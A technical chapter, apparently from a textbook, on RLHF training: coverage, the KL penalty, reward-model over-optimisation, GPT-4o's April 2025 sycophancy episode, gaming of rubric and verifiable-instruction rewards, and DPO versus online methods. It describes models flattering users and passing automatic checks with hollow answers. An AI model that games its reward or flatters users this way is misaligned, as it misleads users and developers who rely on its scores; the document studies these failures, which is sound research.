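Researchers call a model's ability to produce the good answers within a reasonable number of samples its coverage. Chen and colleagues define it with a number N and a policy π that writes the answers the developer wants:

Cov_N = the probability, for an answer y drawn from π, that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

where π̂ is the model under test. Despite the name, this is the share of wanted answers that the model fails to cover, so lower is better. If the developer wants A every time, the ratio is 1/0.2, or 5, and the SFT model covers A for any N above 5. For a wanted answer with a probability of 0.001, N would have to exceed 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that when the number of samples is proportional to N, the reward that best-of-n sampling misses is of the same order as Cov_N. Good coverage is therefore both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to work.

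Chen and colleagues also show that the training loss can be a misleading measure of coverage. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the training data kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. The divergence also grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage did not depend on length. The divergence can even be infinite when coverage is nearly complete. If one demonstrator in 1,000 writes a certain kind of answer and the dataset happens to contain none, a model may give it a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite even though the model has failed to cover only 0.1% of the answers. So the SFT model with the lowest loss isn't necessarily the best one to start RL from. The theory covers SFT only with some caveats, and Chen and colleagues say that the role of coverage is less well understood in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n.

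*TailSFT* (2026) applies the idea to the SFT model that starts RL. It measures coverage by pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers earns the reward, with K close to the number of answers that the RL step will sample. For A with 16 samples, this is the 97% calculated above. A low value for one prompt can still rise during RL, because what a model learns from easier prompts may help with harder ones.

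*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that best-of-n always samples from the same model, while the RL step samples from a policy whose coverage changes as it learns. If the RL step drew only four answers to the child's question, there would be a 41% chance that none was A. The update might then favour B over C, and A could become rarer before the policy had ever received a reward for it.

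Many researchers see reinforcement learning mainly as a way to amplify what a model can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence for this from reasoning tasks, where trained models do better than their base models when each gets a few attempts, but the base models often catch up given many. Similarly, in the example, the optimal policy writes A on 65% of first attempts, compared with 20% for the SFT model, but the SFT model also nearly always produces A at least once in 16 attempts.

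### The SFT model as an anchor

The penalty keeps the policy near the answers that developers used to fit the reward model, where that model's scores are most reliable. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, maximising the reward without a penalty can leave the policy with a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors. In the example, the optimal policy with β at zero would write D every time.

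The penalty doesn't preserve all of the model's earlier abilities. InstructGPT got worse at several academic tasks during the RL step, and Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a larger β would prevent this. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times the normal value, and used GPT-3 as the reference. The reward fell sharply, and the model still didn't recover its earlier scores on two reading-comprehension tests. A likely reason is that the penalty was computed only on customers' prompts, so it didn't measure changes in how the model handled other kinds of text.

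Mixing in pretraining text worked better. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary documents:

J(π) + γ · (average of log π(z) over pretraining texts z)

They set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as RL answers. These are the results for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT model | RL without the mix | RL with the mix |
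|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mix recovered most of the losses and made little difference to how much labelers liked the answers. Part of the decline in translation had already appeared in the SFT model, so reinforcement learning didn't cause all of it.

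Ouyang and colleagues also found that using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the penalty's reference made little difference to the academic tasks. That result doesn't show how the choice affects ordinary answers. GPT-3 is more likely than the SFT model to continue a question with more questions, so by the formula for the optimum, using it as the reference should make answers like C more likely.

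### Whether developers still use the penalty

Early developers adjusted β during training. According to Lambert, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL divergence and had the program change β to reach it. At each update, β rose by 2% if the divergence was at least 20% above the target and fell by 2% if it was at least 20% below. Developers later moved to a small, fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models with verifiable rewards dropped the KL penalty altogether.

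*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty. Researchers who had removed it reasoned that a model must move far from its starting point when it learns to work through problems step by step. According to *Scaling Up RL*, this argument often concerns base models that have had no SFT. For a model that already gives reasonable answers, the penalty made training more stable and helped preserve the variety of its output.

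But in long runs the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward and learning slows down. *Scaling Up RL* addresses this by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. If training reaches the optimum both before and after a reset, then by the formula the SFT model's probabilities are multiplied by exp(r/β) twice. This is equivalent to one round with half the β, so each reset lets the policy move further from the SFT model.

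*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) proposes another compromise. The reference model makes minimal corrections to the policy's answers, and the constraint tightens when the answers get worse and loosens when they improve. In tests on dialogue and code, policies trained this way reached substantially higher rewards while moving far from the reference model. If a learned reward model scored the dialogue answers, a higher reward is not by itself evidence that they were better.

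The most recent recipes for training agents, which use tools over many steps, often omit the penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3 used neither a penalty nor a reference model. He and his colleagues tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Training became less stable when tasks took more than ten turns, but not when they took fewer than five. Lambert attributes this mainly to a growing mismatch between the policy being trained and the version that wrote the answers. Developers now put more effort into limiting that mismatch than into staying close to the starting model.

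These recipes are weak evidence against using the penalty in ordinary RLHF. Lambert attributes the change to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A developer who trains on test results has less need to keep the policy near familiar answers than one who trains on a reward model's prediction of what people prefer.

The starting model still influences the result without the penalty. Lambert cites research in which many policies would solve a new task, but reinforcement learning tended to find one close to the original model because it learned from the model's own answers. The model's KL divergence from the original closely predicted how much it forgot of other tasks (R² = 0.96).

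### The SFT model as the source of the compared answers

InstructGPT's labelers mostly ranked answers from SFT models, so its reward model learned mostly from comparisons of those answers. The SFT model is easier to replace in this role than in its other two, because another model can write the answers for labelers to compare. After the first round of RL, the new policy can write them.

The example shows what a new round of comparisons would add. When a labeler ranks nine answers from the SFT model, D is among them 0.9% of the time, compared with 20% when the answers come from the optimal policy for β = 1. Reinforcement learning has made the reward model's worst mistake common enough that people would often see it. If the developer collects comparisons again, labelers who know the physics can reject D, and the next reward model can give it a low score. If the developer instead continues training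 against the old reward model, D keeps its score of 4, and the policy writes it more often as the penalty weakens.

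## What happens when the proxy is optimised too hard

Whether the extra copies of D matter depends on what each answer is really worth to the child. In the invented example, let A be worth 2, B 0, C −1 and D −2. The reward model's scores match these values for A, B and C, and its only mistake is to score D at 4. The table shows the optimal policy as the developer weakens the KL penalty:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average score | Average true value |
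|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 20% | 69.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| β = 1 | 65.2% | 30.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| β = 0.5 | 74.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 20.4% | 2.31 | 1.09 |
| β = 0.25 | 6.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 93.7% | 3.87 | −1.75 |

The proxy's score rises at every step. The true value also rises at first, as clear answers replace textbook ones, and peaks at about 1.40 when β is near 0.7. It then falls, and at β = 0.25 the child would be much better off with the SFT model. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for further gains in the proxy's score that come with worse answers by the true standard.

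D starts out 200 times rarer than A but scores two points higher. In the formula for the optimum, this difference in score multiplies the ratio of D's probability to A's by exp(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and 2,981 at β = 0.25. Halving β squares the multiplier. D becomes more likely than A once the multiplier exceeds 200, which happens when β drops below about 0.38.

A real training run has to find D by sampling and might never draw it for this question. But flattery can raise scores on many prompts, so a policy that gets high scores for praising one user could learn to praise every user. Liu and colleagues describe the underlying problem in statistical terms: the developer estimates the reward from data, then picks the policy that maximises the estimate. That choice favours answers whose reward is overestimated.

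The general principle is Goodhart's law, whose best-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*). The law is named after an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

The law is too sweeping if taken literally. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour answers that optimisation can make more common. If the reward model had scored C at −7, that error would have been as large as the one for D, but training would only have abandoned C sooner. The rise and fall in the example is also only one possible pattern. The paper cites an analysis of methods that use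 a reward model to choose among finished answers, which found that true quality could improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions.

### Summaries judged by people

OpenAI researchers measured this pattern with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the original posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the policies' summaries. As optimisation increased, labelers' preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with those preferences.

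The reward model may have been weak at judging length. The team had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited versions higher. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Optimisation could exploit this kind of error, though the team didn't show that it caused the decline.

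The alternative proxy was ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When the team used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. A better proxy can therefore be optimised further before quality starts to fall.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the decline precisely would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and called its score the "gold" score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, setting aside a tenth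 of the pairs for testing. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell, and a simple formula fitted each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose gold score counts as zero, then:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b · log d)

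The constants a and b come from fitting the curves, and b is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. Roughly, a describes the initial improvement and b the damage from the proxy's errors. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

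Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt. They then tested its predictions with up to 60,000 samples and found them accurate. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores.

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. The constant b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count, while a barely changed in the reinforcement learning formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. Training on the same comparisons for four epochs made no difference to the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

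A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but both reached their highest gold score at nearly the same KL divergence. The optimisation method mattered much more than policy size. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

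Gao and colleagues also considered what kind of error causes the fall. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each point gained on the proxy raises the gold score by only half a point on average. This slows progress but never reverses it. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. D's high score is an error of this second kind.

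The gold reward model makes the measurements precise, but any mistake it learned from InstructGPT's labelers counts as correct. The experiment on Reddit summaries partly addresses this problem because people judged the results. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

They found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain over the starting policy was roughly proportional to

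√min(K, log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The task resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws.

Once K, the KL divergence from the starting policy, exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving further from that policy brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. Ignoring constants, doubling the useful KL divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, say from 10,000 to 100 million, and increases the gain by only 41%. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is therefore an expensive way to make strong optimisation safe.

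### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. On 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

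OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

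The behaviour contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, which has a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that OpenAI had trained and released a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

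The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If users rated flattering answers too highly, that error would have raised the model's results in both training and the test, so the test ratings could not have exposed it.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned a trial phase before launches for users who wanted to give feedback. It also said it was changing its use of feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

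The case shows that a seemingly reasonable reward signal can damage a widely used assistant. It is weaker evidence for the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, because OpenAI changed the proxy rather than optimising the same one for longer. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

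### Rubrics and automatic checks

Newer kinds of reward have the same weakness. When Motwani and colleagues used a fixed rubric for fiction, the reward kept rising after the stories had stopped improving. The stories also became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

Training models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development, produced a clearer rise and fall. Performance on the chosen criterion improved steadily for 200 steps, but overall story quality, as judged by another model, peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Each criterion was desirable in a story, but optimising for it alone eventually made the story's other qualities worse.

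Automatic checks are harder to fool on what they measure, but they can leave most of the task unmeasured. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with added conditions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation in response to one request without the condition, but when the condition was added, it answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check.

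The team then trained models using these checks as the reward. Across five model configurations, the models met the conditions on an average of 44.9% of test prompts, up from 27.0% before training. Average answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

To protect quality, they tried adding a bonus for answers that the original model considered likely given the request alone. The idea was that an answer which ignores the request should be unlikely. The policy instead learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, these were the results:

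| Training | Conditions met | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Automatic checks | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |

Most of the drop from 3.98 to 1.91 also occurred without the bonus, so the bonus was not the only cause. But it failed to restore quality, and answers went from very short to very long. The developers had added the bonus as a second proxy to correct the first, and the policy exploited both. These results also qualify the view that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation, because five numbers are a small part of what users want from an explanation, whereas a correct final answer may be most of what they want from a maths problem.

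### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual defence is the KL penalty. In the example, β = 1 kept D rare, but a developer who saw only the scores couldn't know that 0.7 was better and 0.25 disastrous. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as early stopping would. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

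A penalty strong enough to prevent the harm can also prevent most of the benefit. When Yoon and colleagues increased the penalty enough to return answer quality to 3.98, the model met the conditions on 23.0% of prompts, barely more than the original 22.2%. Motwani and colleagues added a KL term to their best method for training on fiction, and its win rate on one benchmark fell from 73.9% to 50.5%.

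Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Enormous errors are then not rare enough to be harmless. Suppose that one answer in a million has a mistaken score of 10,000, while the others average zero. If the policy gives that answer once in a thousand times and otherwise answers as before, its average reward rises by about 10, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.006.

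When errors are light-tailed, raising the average score takes a much larger KL divergence. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 takes a KL divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. When they searched for text with unusually high scores, the best they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

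This makes sudden failure at a small KL divergence less of a worry, but the guarantee's other condition, that errors are independent of quality, probably doesn't hold. D scores well because it is flattering and confident, and those same features make it worse. The theorem about heavy tails is also limited, because it proves that harmful policies exist but not that training would find them.

Early stopping needs no penalty, but the developer has to know when to stop. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that reward and KL divergence, the two curves developers normally watch, don't show the decline. In the example, the score rises smoothly from 1.38 to 2.31 to 3.87. Only a separate evaluation shows the turning point, and according to the paper, developers often omit it or run it only at the end of training. The best stopping point also depends on the size of the reward model and the amount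 of data, so a developer can't reuse one from an earlier run. Even with perfect timing, the true value in the example would reach only 1.40, while a policy that always wrote A would reach 2.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

Developers can also combine several reward models in an ensemble and distrust scores on which the models disagree. If three models score D at 4, 1 and −1, a developer who uses the lowest score will rank D below A. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. If all three learned to treat praise as a sign of a good answer, they may all score D at 4, and their agreement will make the wrong score seem reliable. Gao and colleagues also mention substantial correlation between reward models as a reason why results from a simulated standard might not apply to people.

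Fresh comparisons let labelers reject D once the policy has learned to write it. If the next reward model then scores D at −2, the optimal policy writes A 99.9% of the time at β = 0.25, the same optimisation pressure that ruined the earlier policy.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeating this process. If the developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

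d × (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The last term is the gain from collecting new comparisons. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work on repeated RLHF which also found that retraining the reward model slowed over-optimisation, but that the gains shrank over successive rounds.

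Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that the developer picks the pairs without any information about which answers are good. Comparisons of a trained policy's answers break that assumption, so their formula doesn't set a limit on this remedy. The judges' ability to recognise good answers is a firmer limit. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o case came from people using ChatGPT, and even recent feedback of this kind could favour agreeable answers. If labelers enjoy D's praise and don't know the physics, another round of comparisons will confirm its high score.

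A developer can also cap the reward, so that a model gains nothing by pushing a proxy to an extreme. Yoon and colleagues fixed their likelihood bonus this way. They had the original model answer each request with and without the added conditions, and used the likelihoods of those two answers as a lower and an upper limit. An answer got the bonus only if its likelihood fell between the limits, and an answer above the upper limit got no reward at all. Quality on the 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed at 4.01, and the share of prompts where it met the conditions rose to 28.8%. With the checks alone it reached 41.4%, but many of those passes came with poor answers. The upper limit assumes that the original model already answers the request well.

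Relative rewards avoid a fixed target by comparing the policy's answers with each other. In Motwani and colleagues' method, a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so the average reward within a group stays at one half however good the stories become. The policy therefore can't reach a maximum score and stop learning. On one fiction benchmark, replacing absolute rubric scores with relative ones raised the win rate from 57.5% to 69.6%, even without adding criteria during training.

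Relative scoring requires many comparisons, because their number grows roughly with the square of the group size and the judge has to repeat them for every criterion. The benefit also depends on the task. On health questions, where criteria such as listing a treatment's side effects are easier to check, a model trained with absolute scores and a growing list of criteria improved by 13.4%, compared with 14.6% for relative scores. Comparing answers also doesn't correct a judge's bias. If bias makes the judge prefer answer D to A, B and C, D wins every comparison and earns the highest possible reward.

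## Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or an RL step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the formula for the optimal policy in the RL step.

### From the optimum to a loss

Solved for the reward, that formula reads as follows, where π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model:

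r(x, y) = β · log [ π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can compute the normaliser Z(x) for a real model, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' scores. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log [ π\*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β · log [ π\*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] )

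A language model can compute every probability on the right. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π\* and adjusts it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. If a labeler preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log [ π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β · log [ π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] )

This is the reward model's loss, with β times a log ratio in place of each score.

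In the invented example, suppose 88 of 100 labelers prefer A, the clear answer, to B, the textbook one, and β is 1. Before training, the policy equals the SFT model, so every ratio is 1 and the formula predicts an even split. Training raises A's probability relative to B's until the prediction reaches 88%. This multiplies the odds of A against B by 7.4, the same factor as at the optimum of the RL step.

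Training on each comparison makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. As in reward-model training, the update is larger when the labeler's choice contradicts the current prediction. If labelers chose A over B in 88 of 100 comparisons, training settles when the predicted probability of preferring A reaches 88%, because the 88 small updates towards A then balance the 12 large ones towards B. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

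### What remains of the reward model and the SFT model

DPO still produces a reward model, though not as a separate network. Anyone with the trained policy and the reference model can score an answer by computing β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], which researchers call the implicit reward. At the optimum in the example, the implicit reward is 1.18 for A, −0.82 for B and −1.82 for C. Each is the original score (2, 0 or −1) minus 0.82, the logarithm of the normaliser.

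Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward this way loses no generality. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt are equivalent for training, and each group of equivalent rewards includes one that takes the form of this log ratio. The implicit reward is therefore a proxy for human preference in the same sense as an ordinary reward model's score. If labelers tend to choose flattering answers, DPO will make flattery more probable.

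The SFT model is still the policy's starting point and its reference, and often the source of the compared answers. When a public dataset contains answers from a model that isn't publicly available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a base model on the preferred answers, so that the reference assigns reasonable probabilities to the kind of text in the dataset.

However, DPO restrains the policy less reliably than the penalty in the RL step does. Comparisons of A, B and C determine the ratios between their probabilities but not their total probability. A policy that wrote D, the flattering and false answer, half the time and reduced the probabilities of A, B and C in proportion would have exactly the same DPO loss. The RL step computes its penalty on the policy's own answers, so D alone would add 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001), or about 3.1, to the KL divergence. DPO training starts from the SFT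 model, so the policy won't necessarily drift that far.

### Offline and on-policy training

Rafailov and colleagues' first results, from models with up to 6 billion parameters, favoured DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum. For dialogue, the team couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat its base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling in place of PPO.

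Later comparisons were less favourable to DPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes analysis that found DPO performed worse than methods such as PPO. It also describes several studies in which developers collected new preference pairs from the updated model at each round and got much stronger results than with standard DPO.

Standard DPO is offline and uses a fixed set of answers written before training. Online methods use answers from the policy itself. DPO's loss works with either kind of data, so researchers can change the data while keeping the training algorithm the same. For example, a developer can have the policy write new answers, have a reward model pick the better and worse ones, and apply the same loss to the new pairs.

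### Why the detour should not help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning so often works better than training on the comparisons directly. A developer fits the reward model to the comparisons, and when the reward model then labels the policy's new answers, no person makes a new judgment. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, each of these steps can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any.

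They also prove that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to the same policy. The proof compares a global reward model, which gives a finished answer one score, with a local one, which adds up the log probabilities that a policy gives to the answer's tokens. In the simplest version there is no reference model, and the RL step maximises the reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The theorem assumes that

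- global and local reward models can represent the same set of scoring functions
- both kinds of training find the exact optimum.

For simplicity, the proof also treats each optimum as unique. It has three steps:

1. Fitting a global reward model and fitting a policy directly minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss over the same set of functions. They therefore arrive at the same function, and the reward r̂(y) equals log π̂(y), where π̂ is the directly fitted policy.
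2. The RL step finds the policy with the smallest KL divergence from a target distribution proportional to exp(r̂(y)).
3. Since r̂(y) is log π̂(y), exp(r̂(y)) is π̂(y), whose values already add up to 1. The target is π̂ itself, which the policy network can represent, so the RL step returns π̂.

With a reference model, the theorem also assumes that the network can represent the best of all possible policies. It holds for any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover. If the online route does better in practice, at least one assumption must be false.

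### The same data, two results

Swamy and colleagues ran an experiment under conditions close to these, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the Reddit summarisation data. They fine-tuned each base model on about 117,000 demonstrations. They then trained both an offline DPO policy and a global reward model from the resulting SFT model, using the same set of about 93,000 human comparisons.

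For the online version, a policy generated 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. The team kept the optimiser, settings and number of training steps the same for both versions. They drew all the samples for a round at the start instead of drawing new ones after each update, which made the two procedures more alike.

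GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 test posts, and the online version won. It led by about 10 to 12 percentage points when the team varied the number of comparisons. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass through the original comparisons did. The online version scored better on the training objective too, so its advantage didn't depend only on GPT-4o's judgments.

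### Five explanations that fall short

Fresh samples may be valuable in themselves because they give the policy feedback on answers it is likely to write. Swamy and colleagues argue against this but don't test it with an experiment. They argue that the reward model's labels add no information about preferences, and that one could in principle calculate the optimal policy from the reward model without drawing any samples. But training with limited data and computation doesn't reach that optimum, so the choice of answers could still matter.

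Offline DPO might also fail to keep the policy near the reference model, as in the example where it drifts towards D. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. They doubt it is the whole cause, because other researchers added an explicit KL penalty to DPO and still didn't match online methods, and because some methods with no reference model perform well. Their own experiment used the same form of regularisation in both versions, although the same loss can restrain a policy differently when the pairs contain different answers.

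A third possibility is that online training is an easier optimisation problem, even with the same optimiser and number of steps. Redundant data can sometimes reduce the computation needed to find a solution, just as filling in extra squares makes a Sudoku easier even if the puzzle already had only one solution. To test this, the team added prompts from the SFT dataset to the online training, which nearly tripled the amount of data but barely changed the win rate.

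Reward models might make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the team replaced the human comparisons, which included summaries from many models, with pairs written only by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. But online training starting from the SFT model now only matched offline DPO. Part of its lead in the main experiment may therefore have come from training answers that better matched the policy, although the switch from human to GPT-4o labels could also have affected the result.

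Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The team compared a global reward model, a local one without a reference and DPO's implicit reward. The global model predicted held-out comparisons best, followed by the local model and then the implicit reward. When each one chose the best of N summaries, the same order emerged as N grew. Global reward models did generalise better, but they were also better on familiar data, which better generalisation does not explain.

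### A simple judge and a complicated writer

The sixth hypothesis is that the task has a generation–verification gap, meaning that a function that judges text well is simpler than one that writes it well. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The hypothesis concerns what a network can learn from a limited number of comparisons, not whether people judge better than they write.

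Swamy and colleagues use a maze as an example. To judge routes, a reward model only has to learn that a route is good if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to learn which way to turn at every square, so the data must cover every square.

Writing an answer token by token creates a similar problem. Suppose two answers to the child's question begin with "The": B, which scores 0, and a plainer version, which scores 2. After "The", the SFT model continues with B 90% of the time. With β at 1, the value of starting with "The" is ln(0.9 × e⁰ + 0.1 × e²), or 0.49. If the SFT model chose each continuation half the time, the value would be 1.43. A reward model has to fit only the two scores, while a DPO policy also has to fit the value of each opening, which depends on the SFT model's probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a function that gives such values is called a Q-function.

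According to the hypothesis, the online route has an advantage because networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples. The online route fits a simple reward model and then uses RL to find a policy that is optimal for it, so it searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Offline DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the RL step loses nothing, the online route finds the policy that best fits the comparisons within the smaller set.

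Three experiments support this account. In the first, reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries in best-of-N sampling almost as well as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones gave no clear improvement. Both results are expected if a fairly simple function can judge summaries.

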